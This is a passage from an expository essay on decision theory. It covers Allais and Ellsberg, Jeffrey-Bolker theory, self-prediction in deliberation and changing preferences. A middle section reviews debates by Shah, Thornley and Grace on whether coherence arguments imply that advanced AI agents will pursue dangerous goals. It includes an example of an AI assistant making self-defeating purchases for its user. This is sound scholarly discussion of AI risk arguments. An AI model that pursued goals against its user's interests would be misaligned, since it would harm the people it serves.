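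They still count disappointment as a failure, because it reproduces Allais's choices only by violating P2. It does violate P2 if outcomes are sums of money. A defender of redescription can reply that the scores are ordinary expected utilities over outcomes such as "nothing, when the average was 139". P2 then holds, but only trivially, because A and B no longer have the same outcome on balls 12 to 100. The rectangular field assumption also limits this reply, because it would require Savage's agent to rank an act that gave her nothing in every state and still left her 139 below the average.

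Daniel Ellsberg published the third case in 1961. A ball is drawn from an urn containing one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. When a correct bet wins 100 dollars, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If their bets reveal their beliefs, they consider red both more and less probable than black. Ellsberg explained that people prefer bets with known chances. The chances of drawing red and of drawing "black or yellow" are known because one ball is red and the other two are black or yellow, but the number of black balls could be anything from zero to two.

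Baccelli and Mongin redescribe the states, because redescribing the money does not help here. They number the balls, with ball 1 red. This separates which ball is drawn from what colours balls 2 and 3 are. In theories of second-order expected utility, the agent calculates the expected utility of a bet for each possible set of colours, applies a curved function to each result, and averages the new values. The scores below use the square root as the curved function and treat all the balls and all the sets of colours as equally probable.

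| Chance of winning if balls 2 and 3 are | Both black | Black, yellow | Yellow, black | Both yellow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| Bet on black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.493 |
| Bet on red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.803 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 |

The square root penalises bets whose chances vary, so Ellsberg's choices follow from the theory. Baccelli and Mongin consider this the most successful of the three cases. But it succeeds by leaving the outcomes unchanged, and the agent maximises expected utility within each stage but not overall. In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020), they had rejected the philosopher Richard Bradley's redescriptions of both Allais's and Ellsberg's problems. They thought the rival theories inspired by these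 problems showed the limits of expected utility theory more clearly.

### Utility as everything the agent cares about

Schwarz thinks the dispute is largely verbal. Economists want to predict what people will buy, so they define utility over material goods and assume that it doesn't matter how someone came by them. The resulting laws are testable but have counterexamples, because people also care about politeness, fairness and regret. Philosophers mostly want a general account of how to act on one's information and goals, whatever those goals are, so their utility function covers everything the agent ultimately cares about. On this view, adding context doesn't redescribe the outcome, because "500 million francs" was only a partial description of it.

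Schwarz mentions two general ways of specifying outcomes in advance, which answers the charge that redescription is an improvised repair. Outcomes can be complete possible worlds, or propositions specific enough to settle everything that matters to the agent. Neither approach was invented to deal with the Allais paradox. Schwarz is also not troubled by leaving out regret theory and its relatives, because they allow for a few particular concerns, whereas a general theory has to allow for any.

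But Schwarz accepts the charge of emptiness, at least about behaviour. Any behaviour can fit the philosophers' theory, since we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. To get predictions, Schwarz would keep the expected utility rule and restrict the utility function, for instance by assuming regret matters only to a certain degree. The predictions would then come from the restrictions, and Tversky's complaint would apply only to the theory without them.

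### Whole histories as outcomes

An outcome that includes everything an agent might care about can include everything that ever happens. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how little the theory then rules out. Take any agent and write down its policy, meaning the action it would take after each possible history of events. For a history h and an action a, let

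U(h, a) = 1 if the policy selects a after h, and 0 if it does not.

The utility of a complete history is the sum of these values over all its steps. The agent scores 1 at every step, and if it cannot gain extra steps by departing from its policy, no other policy can do better. It therefore maximises expected utility whatever it does and however uncertain its surroundings are. The polite guest has a utility function of this kind, and so does someone who picks slices at random from a list drawn up in advance.

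The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is still true. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, but in a world without chance, someone watching an agent sees only which history came about. The only remaining requirement is that preferences be transitive, which we can meet by ranking the actual history first. Shah thinks the theorem is useful to an agent that already has preferences and probabilities and needs to combine them. The theorem also rules out more behaviour if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one time. But snapshots leave out much of what people value. For example, two guests may have eaten the same amount of cake by the end of an evening, though only one of them was polite.

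### Where a cycle of trades ends

Unrestricted redescription also weakens the money pump argument, one of the best-known arguments for the axioms. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which a person accepts, that leaves her with what she had at the start but less money. Suppose she prefers Vienna to Paris, Rome to Vienna and Paris to Rome, and will pay one euro for each move to a city she prefers. Starting in Paris, she pays to go to Vienna, then to Rome, then back to Paris. She ends up where she started but three euros poorer, which is supposed to show that circular preferences are irrational.

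The money-pump argument assumes that Paris at the end is the same outcome as Paris at the start, which is false if outcomes are histories. A traveller whose utility function gives the highest value to Vienna on the first day, Rome on the second and Paris on the third maximises her utility by making all three payments, because they buy the tour she wants. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) makes the same point with an ordinary holiday, in which someone pays to go to Paris and then pays again to come home, though the airline could describe this as pumping the traveller for money.

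The money pump argument needs a rule that prevents people from counting the two stays in Paris as different. Johan Gustafsson, who has written a book on money pumps, proposes treating outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Schwarz rejects this rule for the same reason he rejects Broome's. Without such a rule, a money pump works only against someone who admits that she cares about nothing except which city she is in and how much money she has. Redescribing outcomes therefore protects the axioms from Sen's and Allais's examples, but it also protects people with circular preferences from the money pump argument.

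### What coherence implies about an agent's goals

Money pumps also feature in an argument about advanced AI, which Thornley (2023) describes and disputes in *There are no coherence theorems*. Its first premise is that theorems prove agents are liable to follow dominated strategies if they cannot be represented as expected utility maximisers. A strategy is dominated if some alternative does better in at least one situation and worse in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI agents will avoid dominated strategies, and the conclusion is that they will be representable as expected utility maximisers. Many people add that such agents will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, which could be dangerous. Thornley denies that the theorems exist, and Tarsney also doubts that the threat of sure losses would turn agents into expected utility maximisers.

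Shah accepts the theorems but objects to the last step of the argument, which infers that an agent has goals from the fact that it can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. A robot that only twitches maximises the utility function U built from its own policy, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". There is no obvious way to exploit either of them, but neither pursues a goal in any ordinary sense.

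Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could contain an excellent model of the world that had no effect on its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but says that this is a fact about builders and not a consequence of the theorems. By contrast, Shah expects that an agent containing an explicit utility function would usually look like it was pursuing a goal, because the function would have to be fairly simple for someone to write it down.

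Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace tries to supply one, arguing that coherence may make some behaviour more probable even if it rules none out. Grace also argues that coherence depends on what an agent wants and believes as well as on what it does, so an agent whose behaviour could be described as coherent may still be in conflict with itself.

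Grace's example is an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes mornings. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. If it instead wants its user to have a good membership and to keep her money, but weighs these aims differently each time it compares two offers, then both it and its makers have a reason to change how it weighs them. Grace expects such changes to be small. An agent willing to trade anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about 12, and is very unlikely to end up wanting one particular sequence of trades for its own sake. Since agents that undo their own work achieve less, Grace concludes that pressure towards coherence is probably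 also pressure towards pursuing goals effectively.

This reply requires a realist reading of utility, in which the assistant has wants that exist apart from its choices and that its choices can fail to serve. A constructivist, for whom preferences only summarise choices, cannot justify saying that the assistant wanted the cheaper membership rather than the sequence it bought. Grace admits that it is unclear what incoherent preferences are, and suggests that they might be separate rules for choosing between particular pairs of options. The strength of the pressure is also unknown. Grace notes that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Shah's point remains logically correct, but it does not establish which kinds of agent are likely to exist.

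### Goals that depend on the whole map from moves to outcomes

A guest's rule of taking the second-largest slice fits into a few words, while a utility function over histories that reproduces it is a long list of the rule's results. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, propose to model the rule itself. Let X be the set of moves an agent can make and R the set of outcomes. A context is a function p from X to R, which gives the outcome of every move. The agent's goal is then a function that takes the whole context as its input. A selection function gives the moves that the agent would accept in that context, and a quantifier gives the outcomes that she would consider good:

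ε: (X → R) → sets of moves

φ: (X → R) → sets of outcomes

Maximising utility is a special case, in which ε picks the moves with the highest value of p. Another is the rule of a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. One could invent a utility function that is highest for that wine, but Hedges and colleagues think this would misdescribe how the diner chooses. They cite Sen, who wrote that "as if" preferences of this sort "need not have any intuitive plausibility seen as preference". Someone who obeys a moral rule, for example, may not want the result. The invented function would also have to be rebuilt for every new wine list, even though the diner's rule stays the same.

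Hedges and colleagues call a goal context-dependent if it depends on which move leads to which outcome, not only on which outcomes are available. By this definition the diner's goal is context-independent, since it depends only on the set of prices, and the polite guest's goal is too. An honest worker who maximises her pay among legal jobs has a context-dependent goal. If a legal job pays 50 and an illegal one pays 80, she accepts 50. If the two salaries are swapped, she accepts 80, although the available sums are the same. A less scrupulous worker might also take only legal jobs until the illegal job pays more than some threshold, and then take whichever job pays most.

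In the most unusual example, three judges choose between two contestants by majority vote. One of them, whom Hedges and colleagues call a Keynesian agent, doesn't care who wins but wants to have voted for the winner. His context p gives the winner for each vote he could cast, and he looks for a fixed point of p, a vote x such that p(x) = x. If both other judges vote for the first contestant, he must do the same. If they disagree, his vote decides the contest and either choice satisfies him. We could assign a utility of 1 to voting for the winner and 0 to voting for the loser, but we would first have to work out who wins in each case, which the judge does himself under the fixed-point rule.

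Selection functions are no harder to fit to behaviour than utility functions over histories. Even a robot that makes the same move in every context has a selection function, so this framework does not answer Tversky's complaint either. Its advantage is that someone can state a rule once and apply it to new contexts. But Hedges and colleagues offer no counterpart to averaging utilities weighted by probability. If the honest worker does not know what each job will pay, she can use her rule to exclude some jobs, but she still needs a way to choose among the rest.

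## Assigning value to propositions instead of outcomes

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey kept the idea that a person should average values weighted by their probabilities, but he dropped the separate list of outcomes. In his book *The Logic of Decision* (1965), beliefs and desires are both about propositions, such as "it will rain" or "I will get a place at the university". The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, so decision theorists call the theory Jeffrey-Bolker.

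Savage put states, acts and outcomes in separate categories. Jeffrey thought the line between states and outcomes depends on who is deciding. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley 2015) gives the example of flooding in low-lying areas, which is a state of the world for someone buying a house and a consequence for someone setting environmental policy. In Jeffrey's theory, states, outcomes and acts are all propositions, and acts are the ones an agent can make true at will.

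### The averaging rule

The propositions form an algebra, which means that if it contains A and B, it also contains "not A", "A or B" and "A and B". Every proposition except the contradiction has a probability P and a desirability des. For any A and B that cannot both be true,

des(A or B) = [P(A) · des(A) + P(B) · des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Dividing by P(A) + P(B) turns the weights into the probabilities of A and of B given that one of them is true. The desirability of a proposition is therefore the value the agent expects if it is true, or how much she would welcome learning that it is.

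The university applicant can now give her own application a probability. Suppose she thinks she is as likely to apply as not, and still gives herself a 0.4 chance of a place if she does. Then the probability that she applies and gets in is 0.2, and the probability that she applies and is unsuccessful is 0.3. With the same values as before,

des(apply) = [0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × (−10)] / (0.2 + 0.3) = 2.

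Not applying has a desirability of 0, so she should apply, as she should in Savage's theory.

She gets the same answer if she describes the possibilities in more detail. Suppose the desirability of 20 for a place is an average, because she might enjoy the course (probability 0.15, desirability 30) or hate it (probability 0.05, desirability −10). Averaging over all three possibilities gives (4.5 − 0.5 − 3)/0.5, which is again 2. Unlike in Savage's small worlds, the level of detail makes no difference, as long as the agent's judgements about broad propositions are averages of her judgements about narrower ones.

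Jeffrey's theory also relaxes two of Savage's restrictions. Mr Smith can value the same money differently depending on whether his wife lives, because "I win 100 and my wife lives" and "I win 100 and my wife dies" are different propositions. The theory also allows an act to change the probability of a state. In Bradley's example, buying health insurance may lead people to take less care of their health. Savage would have to find states that the purchase does not affect, such as genetic and environmental factors. In Jeffrey's theory, the buyer uses the probability of falling ill given that she is insured.

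### Bolker's axioms

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, starts from a ranking of propositions and shows when probabilities and desirabilities can represent it. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy two further axioms.

Under the averaging axiom, if A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, she ranks "A or B" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B". The applicant must therefore rank applying above applying and failing, and below applying and getting in. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that this axiom is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Independence covers mixtures in any proportion, while in Bolker's theory propositions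 always combine with the probabilities they already have.

The other axiom, impartiality, provides a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B each have a desirability of 0, and C, which is incompatible with both, has a desirability of 20 and a probability of 0.2. If A also has a probability of 0.2, "A or C" has a desirability of 10. If B has a probability of 0.6, "B or C" has a desirability of 5. The agent is indifferent between the two combinations only if A and B are equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever C we use, provided that C's desirability differs from that of A and B.

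It is hard to see why anyone who does not already accept the averaging formula should accept the impartiality axiom. Broome admits this but thinks Savage's P4 has the same defect, since it makes a similar claim about bets with different prizes. Mongin and Baccelli agree that impartiality has no independent justification. In *The Logic of Decision* (1998), his notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker still listed doing without impartiality as a challenge, three decades after the theorem.

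Bolker also assumes that the algebra is atomless, meaning that every proposition except the contradiction can be split into narrower ones. Broome illustrates this with one of Savage's own outcomes, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might or might not get cramp, and if she gets cramp she might or might not drown. How much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these results are, and the same is true of swimming with cramp. In an atomless algebra every proposition can be divided further in this way, so none describes a single possible world or has a value independent of the agent's beliefs. Broome accepts that complete possible worlds might still serve as final outcomes, but the theory does not need them. The AI researcher Abram Demski uses this feature to argue against computable utility functions over worlds.

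Mongin and Baccelli object that these conditions on the algebra are very specialised. Up to relabelling, the only structure that meets them is the algebra of measurable subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, with sets that differ by measure zero counted as the same. Versions of the theorem exist for finite algebras, but they lack a uniqueness result. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, defends the conditions as requiring only that a person's rankings could be extended to such an algebra, so the person does not have to rank infinitely many propositions now. Joyce does not think the same defence works for Savage's constant acts, because a reasonable person may consider them impossible.

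### How much the ranking determines

Savage's theorem leaves open only the zero and unit of utility. Bolker's leaves more open. If P and des represent a person's ranking, so do P′ and des′, where

P′(A) = P(A) · [c · des(A) + d]

des′(A) = [a · des(A) + b] / [c · des(A) + d].

The conditions are that ad − bc is positive, that c · des(A) + d is positive for every A, and that c · des(A) + d equals 1 when A is certain to be true. For the applicant, "I apply or I don't" is certain to be true and has a desirability of 1, the average of 2 and 0. If we take a = 40/21, b = 0, c = 1/21 and d = 20/21, we get the last two columns of this table.

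| | P | des | P′ | des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply and get a place | 0.2 | 20 | 8/21 | 20 |
| Apply and fail | 0.3 | −10 | 3/21 | −40 |
| Do not apply | 0.5 | 0 | 10/21 | 0 |
| Apply | 0.5 | 2 | 11/21 | 3.6 |

As long as no proposition in her algebra is as bad as −20 on the original scale, both versions rank every proposition in the same order. But in the first, she mildly dislikes failure and thinks she has a 40% chance of a place if she applies, while in the second she dreads failure and puts the chance at 73%. The difference in value between a place and staying out is also twice the difference between staying out and failure in the first version, but only half of it in the second.

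A preference about an artificial lottery could distinguish the two versions. If a fair coin determined whether the university accepted her, applying would be worth 5 on the original values and −10 on the new ones, so we could ask whether she would rather stay out. Savage's agent must have an answer to such questions. Bolker's agent need not, because she does not believe that a coin decides admissions. A commenter on *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* considers this an advantage of Bolker's theory, since people need preferences only about the situation they believe they are in.

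The contrast with Savage is smaller than the two theorems suggest, because preferences alone do not settle probabilities in his theory either, as the example of dollars and yen showed. In Savage's theory the rescaling factor can differ from state to state, whereas in Bolker's theorem it depends only on desirability. Once we have chosen a zero and a unit in Bolker's theorem, only the value of c can still vary.

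There are two known ways to remove it. The first is to let desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. Then c must be 0, since otherwise c · des(A) + d would be negative for some A. Savage's theory does not allow unlimited utilities, because prizes of ever greater utility could be combined into a gamble of infinite value. Jeffrey's theory can allow them, because his agent does not have to consider gambles with made-up probabilities. Mongin and Baccelli find this solution artificial, and Broome admits that nobody has explained clearly what is special about a person whose preferences have no limits. The second solution, Joyce's, is to add the person's judgements about which propositions are more probable as separate data. Mongin and Baccelli reply that this gives up the project of deriving beliefs from preferences alone. Joyce thinks that project was a mistake, and the difficulty of learning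 Mr Smith's beliefs from his bets supports this view.

### Richness and austerity

The online essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends Jeffrey's theory for embedded agents. It argues that if an agent is one more physical system in the world she reasons about, a model of her point of view should be rich, covering every proposition she can entertain, including those about herself. The model should also be austere, leaving out whatever she considers impossible.

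According to the essay, Savage's theory fails on both counts. His states can include the possibility that the applicant will lose interest by next year, but they cannot include the choice she is making now, because acts and states are different kinds of thing. His theory is also not austere, because its rectangular field assumption requires the agent to rank acts she considers impossible, such as one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it does not.

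In Jeffrey's theory, "I will apply" and "next month I will be 90% sure of a place" belong to the same algebra as "it will rain". The algebra also contains unusual combinations of propositions, but these do not require strange causal links. For example, if the applicant thinks that a coin could land either way and that tomorrow could be wet or dry, her algebra contains "heads and dry, or tails and wet". This would only be a coincidence, and she judges its probability by her actual beliefs about coins and weather. In Savage's theory, the corresponding act would make the coin control the weather.

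Bolker leaves propositions with probability zero out of his theory. If B had a probability of zero, "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A, which the averaging axiom forbids when the agent prefers one of A and B to the other. Broome thinks leaving them out may be acceptable for one person, but a theory about a group must then assume that everyone considers the same things impossible. Mongin and Baccelli think it is a serious drawback even for one person, because people who make a series of choices have to consider events of probability zero, including acts they are sure they will not perform.

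The algebra can include propositions about the agent's future beliefs, but Bolker's axioms do not specify how she should arrive at probabilities for them. The essay does not claim to solve every problem about embedded agents.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

Some philosophers deny that an agent can have probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view was that deliberation crowds out prediction. If this view is right, the applicant cannot assign 0.5 to applying while she is making up her mind, and Jeffrey's theory lacks probabilities that were supposed to make it an improvement on Savage's.

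One argument for Levi's view relies on betting. Ordinarily, someone who pays 3 for a bet that returns 8 if an event happens must think the event has at least a 3/8 chance. But if we offer the applicant this bet on her own application, she can accept it, apply, and come out 5 ahead. She would do this whether she had put her chance of applying at 10% or 90%. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, conclude that if we define degrees of belief by choices among bets, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey did in the 1920s, an agent has no degrees of belief about her present options.

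Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the definition because a bet can change the probability it is supposed to measure, as the manager's bets on a promotion did. For example, someone who is almost certain to fall asleep tonight might lie awake worrying if she stood to win a million dollars by sleeping. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, takes such cases to show only that probabilities and betting are less closely connected than they seem.

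Levi also argued that an agent who is certain she will choose rationally can rule out every irrational option in advance. Only rational options are then left, so the principles of rational choice have nothing to exclude. Hájek replies that a rational person can doubt her own rationality. Even if she is certain that she will choose well, she may still need to work out which option is best, and she cannot rule out the others until she has. Hájek adds that someone who is sure she will order red wine can still order white.

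Hájek also thinks that a ban on assigning probabilities to one's own choices would rule out probabilities for other events. If a man is deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he could not assign a probability to her worrying either. And people usually have evidence about what they will choose, such as what they chose last time or a slight inclination they can feel.

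The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn objected that the probabilities agents assign to their own acts have no use in making a decision. He is right about ranking options, because the probability of the act cancels out. If the applicant's probability of applying rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the probabilities of the two results become 0.36 and 0.54, and the desirability of applying is (7.2 − 5.4)/0.9, which is still 2. But the probability of applying does affect the value she assigns to other propositions. The news that the university is disposed to accept her is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 if she is as likely to apply as not, and 0.9 × 20 = 18 if she is 90% likely to apply.

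Hájek also describes how Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a gradual change in these probabilities. The agent compares each option with her present prospects and raises the probability of any option that is better. The applicant's prospects are worth 1 when she is undecided. Applying is worth 2, so she raises its probability, perhaps to 0.9. Her prospects are then worth 1.8, which is still less than 2, so she continues until she is virtually certain to apply.

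Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. Joyce, who opposes Levi, treats an agent's intentions as a kind of belief, while Ramsey distinguished the two. Joyce also accepts that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. This is close to what Levi's supporters wanted, and it leaves Jeffrey's theory mostly intact. To rank her options, the applicant needs only the probability of a place given that she applies. Hájek would take such conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. The applicant would then have no probability for applying while she deliberated, so she could not use the averaging rule to value news about the university, but she could still choose.

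### Which propositions the agent controls

"I get a place" is more desirable to the applicant than "I apply", but only the second is up to her. The algebra, probabilities and desirabilities don't show this difference, so someone using the theory has to add a list of the propositions the agent can make true. Mongin and Baccelli consider this a basic weakness. They think blurring the difference between acts, states and consequences evades the problem of how to represent them, and they quote Bolker's admission that the distinction is "often useful".

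A list of options is not enough if acts are evidence of things they do not cause. Broome's example is a game between a woman and her twin, who thinks much as she does. Neither can influence the other, and each cares only about her own payoff. The table gives the woman's payoffs.

| | Twin is nice | Twin is nasty |
|---|---|---|
| Be nice | 5 | 0 |
| Be nasty | 7 | 1 |

Suppose she is 90% sure that her twin will act as she does. Then being nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and being nasty has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But whatever her twin does, she gets more by being nasty.

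According to evidential decision theory, she should make the most desirable proposition true and so be nice, but according to causal decision theory, she should consider only what her act would bring about and so be nasty. Broome thinks that most people would side with the causal theory and that Jeffrey's theory is mistaken as a guide to action, but he defends Jeffrey's theory as a theory of value. Learning that she was going to be nice would be good news for the woman, since her twin would probably be nice too, and causal decision theory cannot express this.

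*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* responds by separating the framework that represents an agent's beliefs and desires from the rule for choosing an act. Jeffrey's framework is compatible with both evidential and causal decision theory. Joyce supports this with a theorem about an agent's probabilities and preferences under a supposition. The theorem yields evidential decision theory if she supposes an act as she would a piece of news, and causal decision theory if she has suitable causal beliefs and supposes that she brings the act about. Joyce concludes that the two theories agree about value but disagree about the standpoint from which to judge an act.

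The separation is not quite complete, because a causal rule needs more precise probabilities than Bolker's theorem provides. The two versions of the applicant agreed on every ranking because the averaging formula always weights a proposition by its own probability. They disagreed about the application decided by a coin because its weights were not those probabilities. The causal rule also uses other weights, since it ignores what an act reveals about the twin. Mongin and Baccelli raise the same problem for Bradley, who adds conditional propositions to Jeffrey's theory to rebuild Savage's acts. Joyce's theorem avoids the problem by using comparisons of probability to obtain a unique probability function.

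Even with this addition, the theory takes the agent's causal beliefs as given. One co-author of the essay thinks Jeffrey's framework needs further work to represent how an agent comes to see herself as having control over anything.

### What stays fixed

Jeffrey's theory requires a fixed algebra of propositions, though not a list of complete outcomes. The applicant can combine and divide the propositions she has, but if three years of study give her an idea she could not have formed before, no combination of the old propositions will express it.

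The theory also drops the requirement that a prize be worth the same in every state. But at any one time each proposition has a single desirability, which it keeps in every combination. "I get a place" counts for 20 in both "I get a place or I fail" and "I get a place or I don't apply". The polite guest therefore cannot value "I take the medium slice" differently on different menus. As in Savage's theory, we have to include the menu in the proposition, and Tversky's complaint about unlimited redescription still applies.

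Desirabilities can also change over time, since Bolker's axioms concern only a single ranking. When an agent learns that E is true, the usual way to update is to give each proposition A the desirability that "A and E" had before. If the applicant learns that she would hate the course, the desirability of a place falls from 20 to −10. The desirability of "a place on a course I hate" was already −10 and stays there, so only her beliefs seem to have changed. But if that value changed too, the cause could again be new information, this time about the various ways of hating a course. In an atomless algebra she can always divide a proposition further, so she never reaches one whose value depends on her desires alone.

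## Whether a change of preference is more than new information

If the applicant learns that the course has poor teachers, she may come to prefer carpentry. She still wants a good education but has learned that this course won't give her one. Philosophers call this a derived change of preference. But she might come to prefer carpentry without learning anything about either career, because intellectual work no longer appeals to her. That would be a fundamental change of preference, one that new information does not explain.

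New information can cause a fundamental change of preference without providing a reason for it. A letter announcing a friend's death may leave a sociable man with no wish to go to parties, even though it contains no information about parties. Bradley doubts that any preference is wholly independent of belief, since even someone who wants to be rich would stop wanting it if she thought envious neighbours would kill her. But a preference that depends on beliefs can still change while those beliefs stay the same. In Jeffrey's theory we can always suppose that some more detailed belief has changed, but nothing in the theory shows that one has.

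If every apparent change of taste were derived, one utility function could represent a person's preferences for her whole life. People who defend this view include the person's own tastes in the description of each outcome. On their account, someone who hated broccoli and now likes it has always valued "eating broccoli and enjoying it" and always disliked "eating broccoli and hating it", and only her circumstances have changed.

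### Tastes as permanent as mountains

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They assume that people do not want the goods they buy for their own sake. A household combines goods with its time and skills to produce what Stigler and Becker call commodities, and its utility depends only on the amounts of these:

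U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ).

Each commodity has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit. When people's behaviour changes, Stigler and Becker look for a change in these prices or in incomes, and keep U fixed.

Stigler and Becker's first example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that listening builds a skill. Suppose an hour of listening gives a novice one unit of "music appreciation" and an experienced listener two. Each unit takes the experienced listener half as much time, so she consumes more. If she consumes three times as many units as she did as a novice, she spends 50% more time listening. On this account, she listens more because she has become better at appreciating music, not because her taste for it has grown.

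Heroin works the other way, because using it makes later euphoria harder to produce. Suppose a dose at first yields 10 units of euphoria and later only 5, so the price of euphoria doubles. A user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 now needs 1.6 doses instead of one. He takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his utility function hasn't changed. The explanation works only if his demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that it falls by proportionally less than the price rises. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes addiction, not the reverse. They also predict that a tax would only slightly reduce addicts' use of a harmful drug but would greatly reduce the use of something beneficially addictive.

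Stigler and Becker explain fashion as a competition for social distinction. New clothes provide distinction only until other people catch up, so when others spend more, each person has to spend more to keep her place. A general rise in incomes should therefore increase her spending on distinction by more than a rise in her own income alone. For this reason, they expect rich countries to pay more attention to fashion than poor ones, even if everyone's tastes are the same.

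Stigler and Becker admit that nobody could prove their hypothesis directly, and they defend it on practical grounds. A change of taste can account for any behaviour, so they call appeals to changing tastes a "convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis has stalled. This is a fair warning, but Bradley has replied that the assumptions needed to keep tastes constant may be just as ad hoc. Nobody has measured a drug user's stock of "euphoric capital", for instance. And if preferences are states of the brain, it would be surprising if heroin, which acts on the brain, changed the cost of euphoria but left every preference intact. This point matters mainly to realists about utility. A constructivist can choose between the two accounts by asking which predicts better, as Stigler and Becker wanted to do.

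### A theme park at ninety

Pettigrew examines a similar view, which he calls the Unchanging Utility Solution. In one of his examples, Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety, if he lives that long, provided he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but will probably not enjoy it at ninety, and it seems clear that he should refuse. The Unchanging Utility Solution explains this by saying that Erik values bodily pleasure at every age and only its sources will change. Similarly, someone who prefers £10 to $10 on Monday, and $10 to £10 on Friday, may have wanted purchasing power all week while the exchange rate moved.

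This also explains what is wrong with an argument Pettigrew's brother once gave. He said he shouldn't learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating it, and he hates it. But if he will enjoy broccoli in two months, he should now assign a high utility to eating it then.

On this view, we evaluate a whole life by measuring how much the person gets, at each moment, of what she wants at that moment, and then combining the results, perhaps by adding them up. Suppose someone prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and gets 3 units of pleasure from the flavour she prefers that day and 1 from the other. A week with lemon on Monday and chocolate on Friday is worth 6, and a week with the reverse order is worth 2. Her utility function over whole weeks stays the same even though her preferred flavour changes from day to day.

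Pettigrew accepts this analysis for ice cream and theme parks but not for every change. In his example, Aneri is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She currently values conformity slightly more than self-direction, which suits the conservation job fairly well. Police work allows very little self-direction, but she expects that joining the police would make her value conformity much more, so that police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her now. It is hard to name anything like pleasure or purchasing power that she would value equally before and after the change. The best candidate is getting whatever she endorses at the time. One could object that endorsing something is a way of valuing it, so her values have changed after all. Pettigrew thinks the method still works, because we can score each moment by what she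 endorses then.

But Pettigrew finds the resulting advice unconvincing. It requires Aneri to join the police, and would do so no matter how drastically her values were going to change, as long as her new job satisfied her new values better. He asks what it would mean to value something if one were happy to exchange it for any other value that was easier to satisfy.

In a second example, Chinara is thinking of writing a novel. While writing, she would care a great deal about having written a book and very little about the daily work. From talking to other writers, she expects to stop caring once it is finished. She would then never have what she wanted while she wanted it, so nothing counts in favour of the novel under this method. Pettigrew thinks it would be rational to write it. We could fix this by scoring each moment by how much she then values her life as a whole, including the finished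 book. Pettigrew does not object to that version, but it allows her values to change, and only their sum stays the same.

The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* pairs a case like Erik's with a change of political opinion. Someone with liberal views on immigration expects to hold illiberal ones in twenty years, and she can choose now which policy her country will have then. An illiberal policy would satisfy the preferences she will have by then, just as a quiet holiday would suit Erik at ninety. But she thinks her future opinion is wrong, not just a different taste, so she has no reason to satisfy it in advance. The Unchanging Utility Solution works for Erik because he has no such objection to what he will enjoy later.

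### Properties that start to matter

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) argues that learning cannot explain every change of preference. Someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule only moves probability between possibilities she has already considered, so becoming aware of a new possibility could not change her preferences. Learning also rules possibilities out permanently, so a person who kept switching between the same two preferences would need a huge number of finely divided outcomes to keep learning about. And someone with a fixed utility function has no reason to restrict her own later choices, but an alcoholic may stay out of a bar because he expects that once inside he would want to drink.

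The objection about switching does not apply if tastes are part of a person's circumstances, since the ice cream eater switches twice a week without learning anything. The alcoholic is a harder case because he sees the desire itself as the danger, yet on the Unchanging Utility Solution, the fact that a drink would give him what he wanted at that moment counts in favour of going in.

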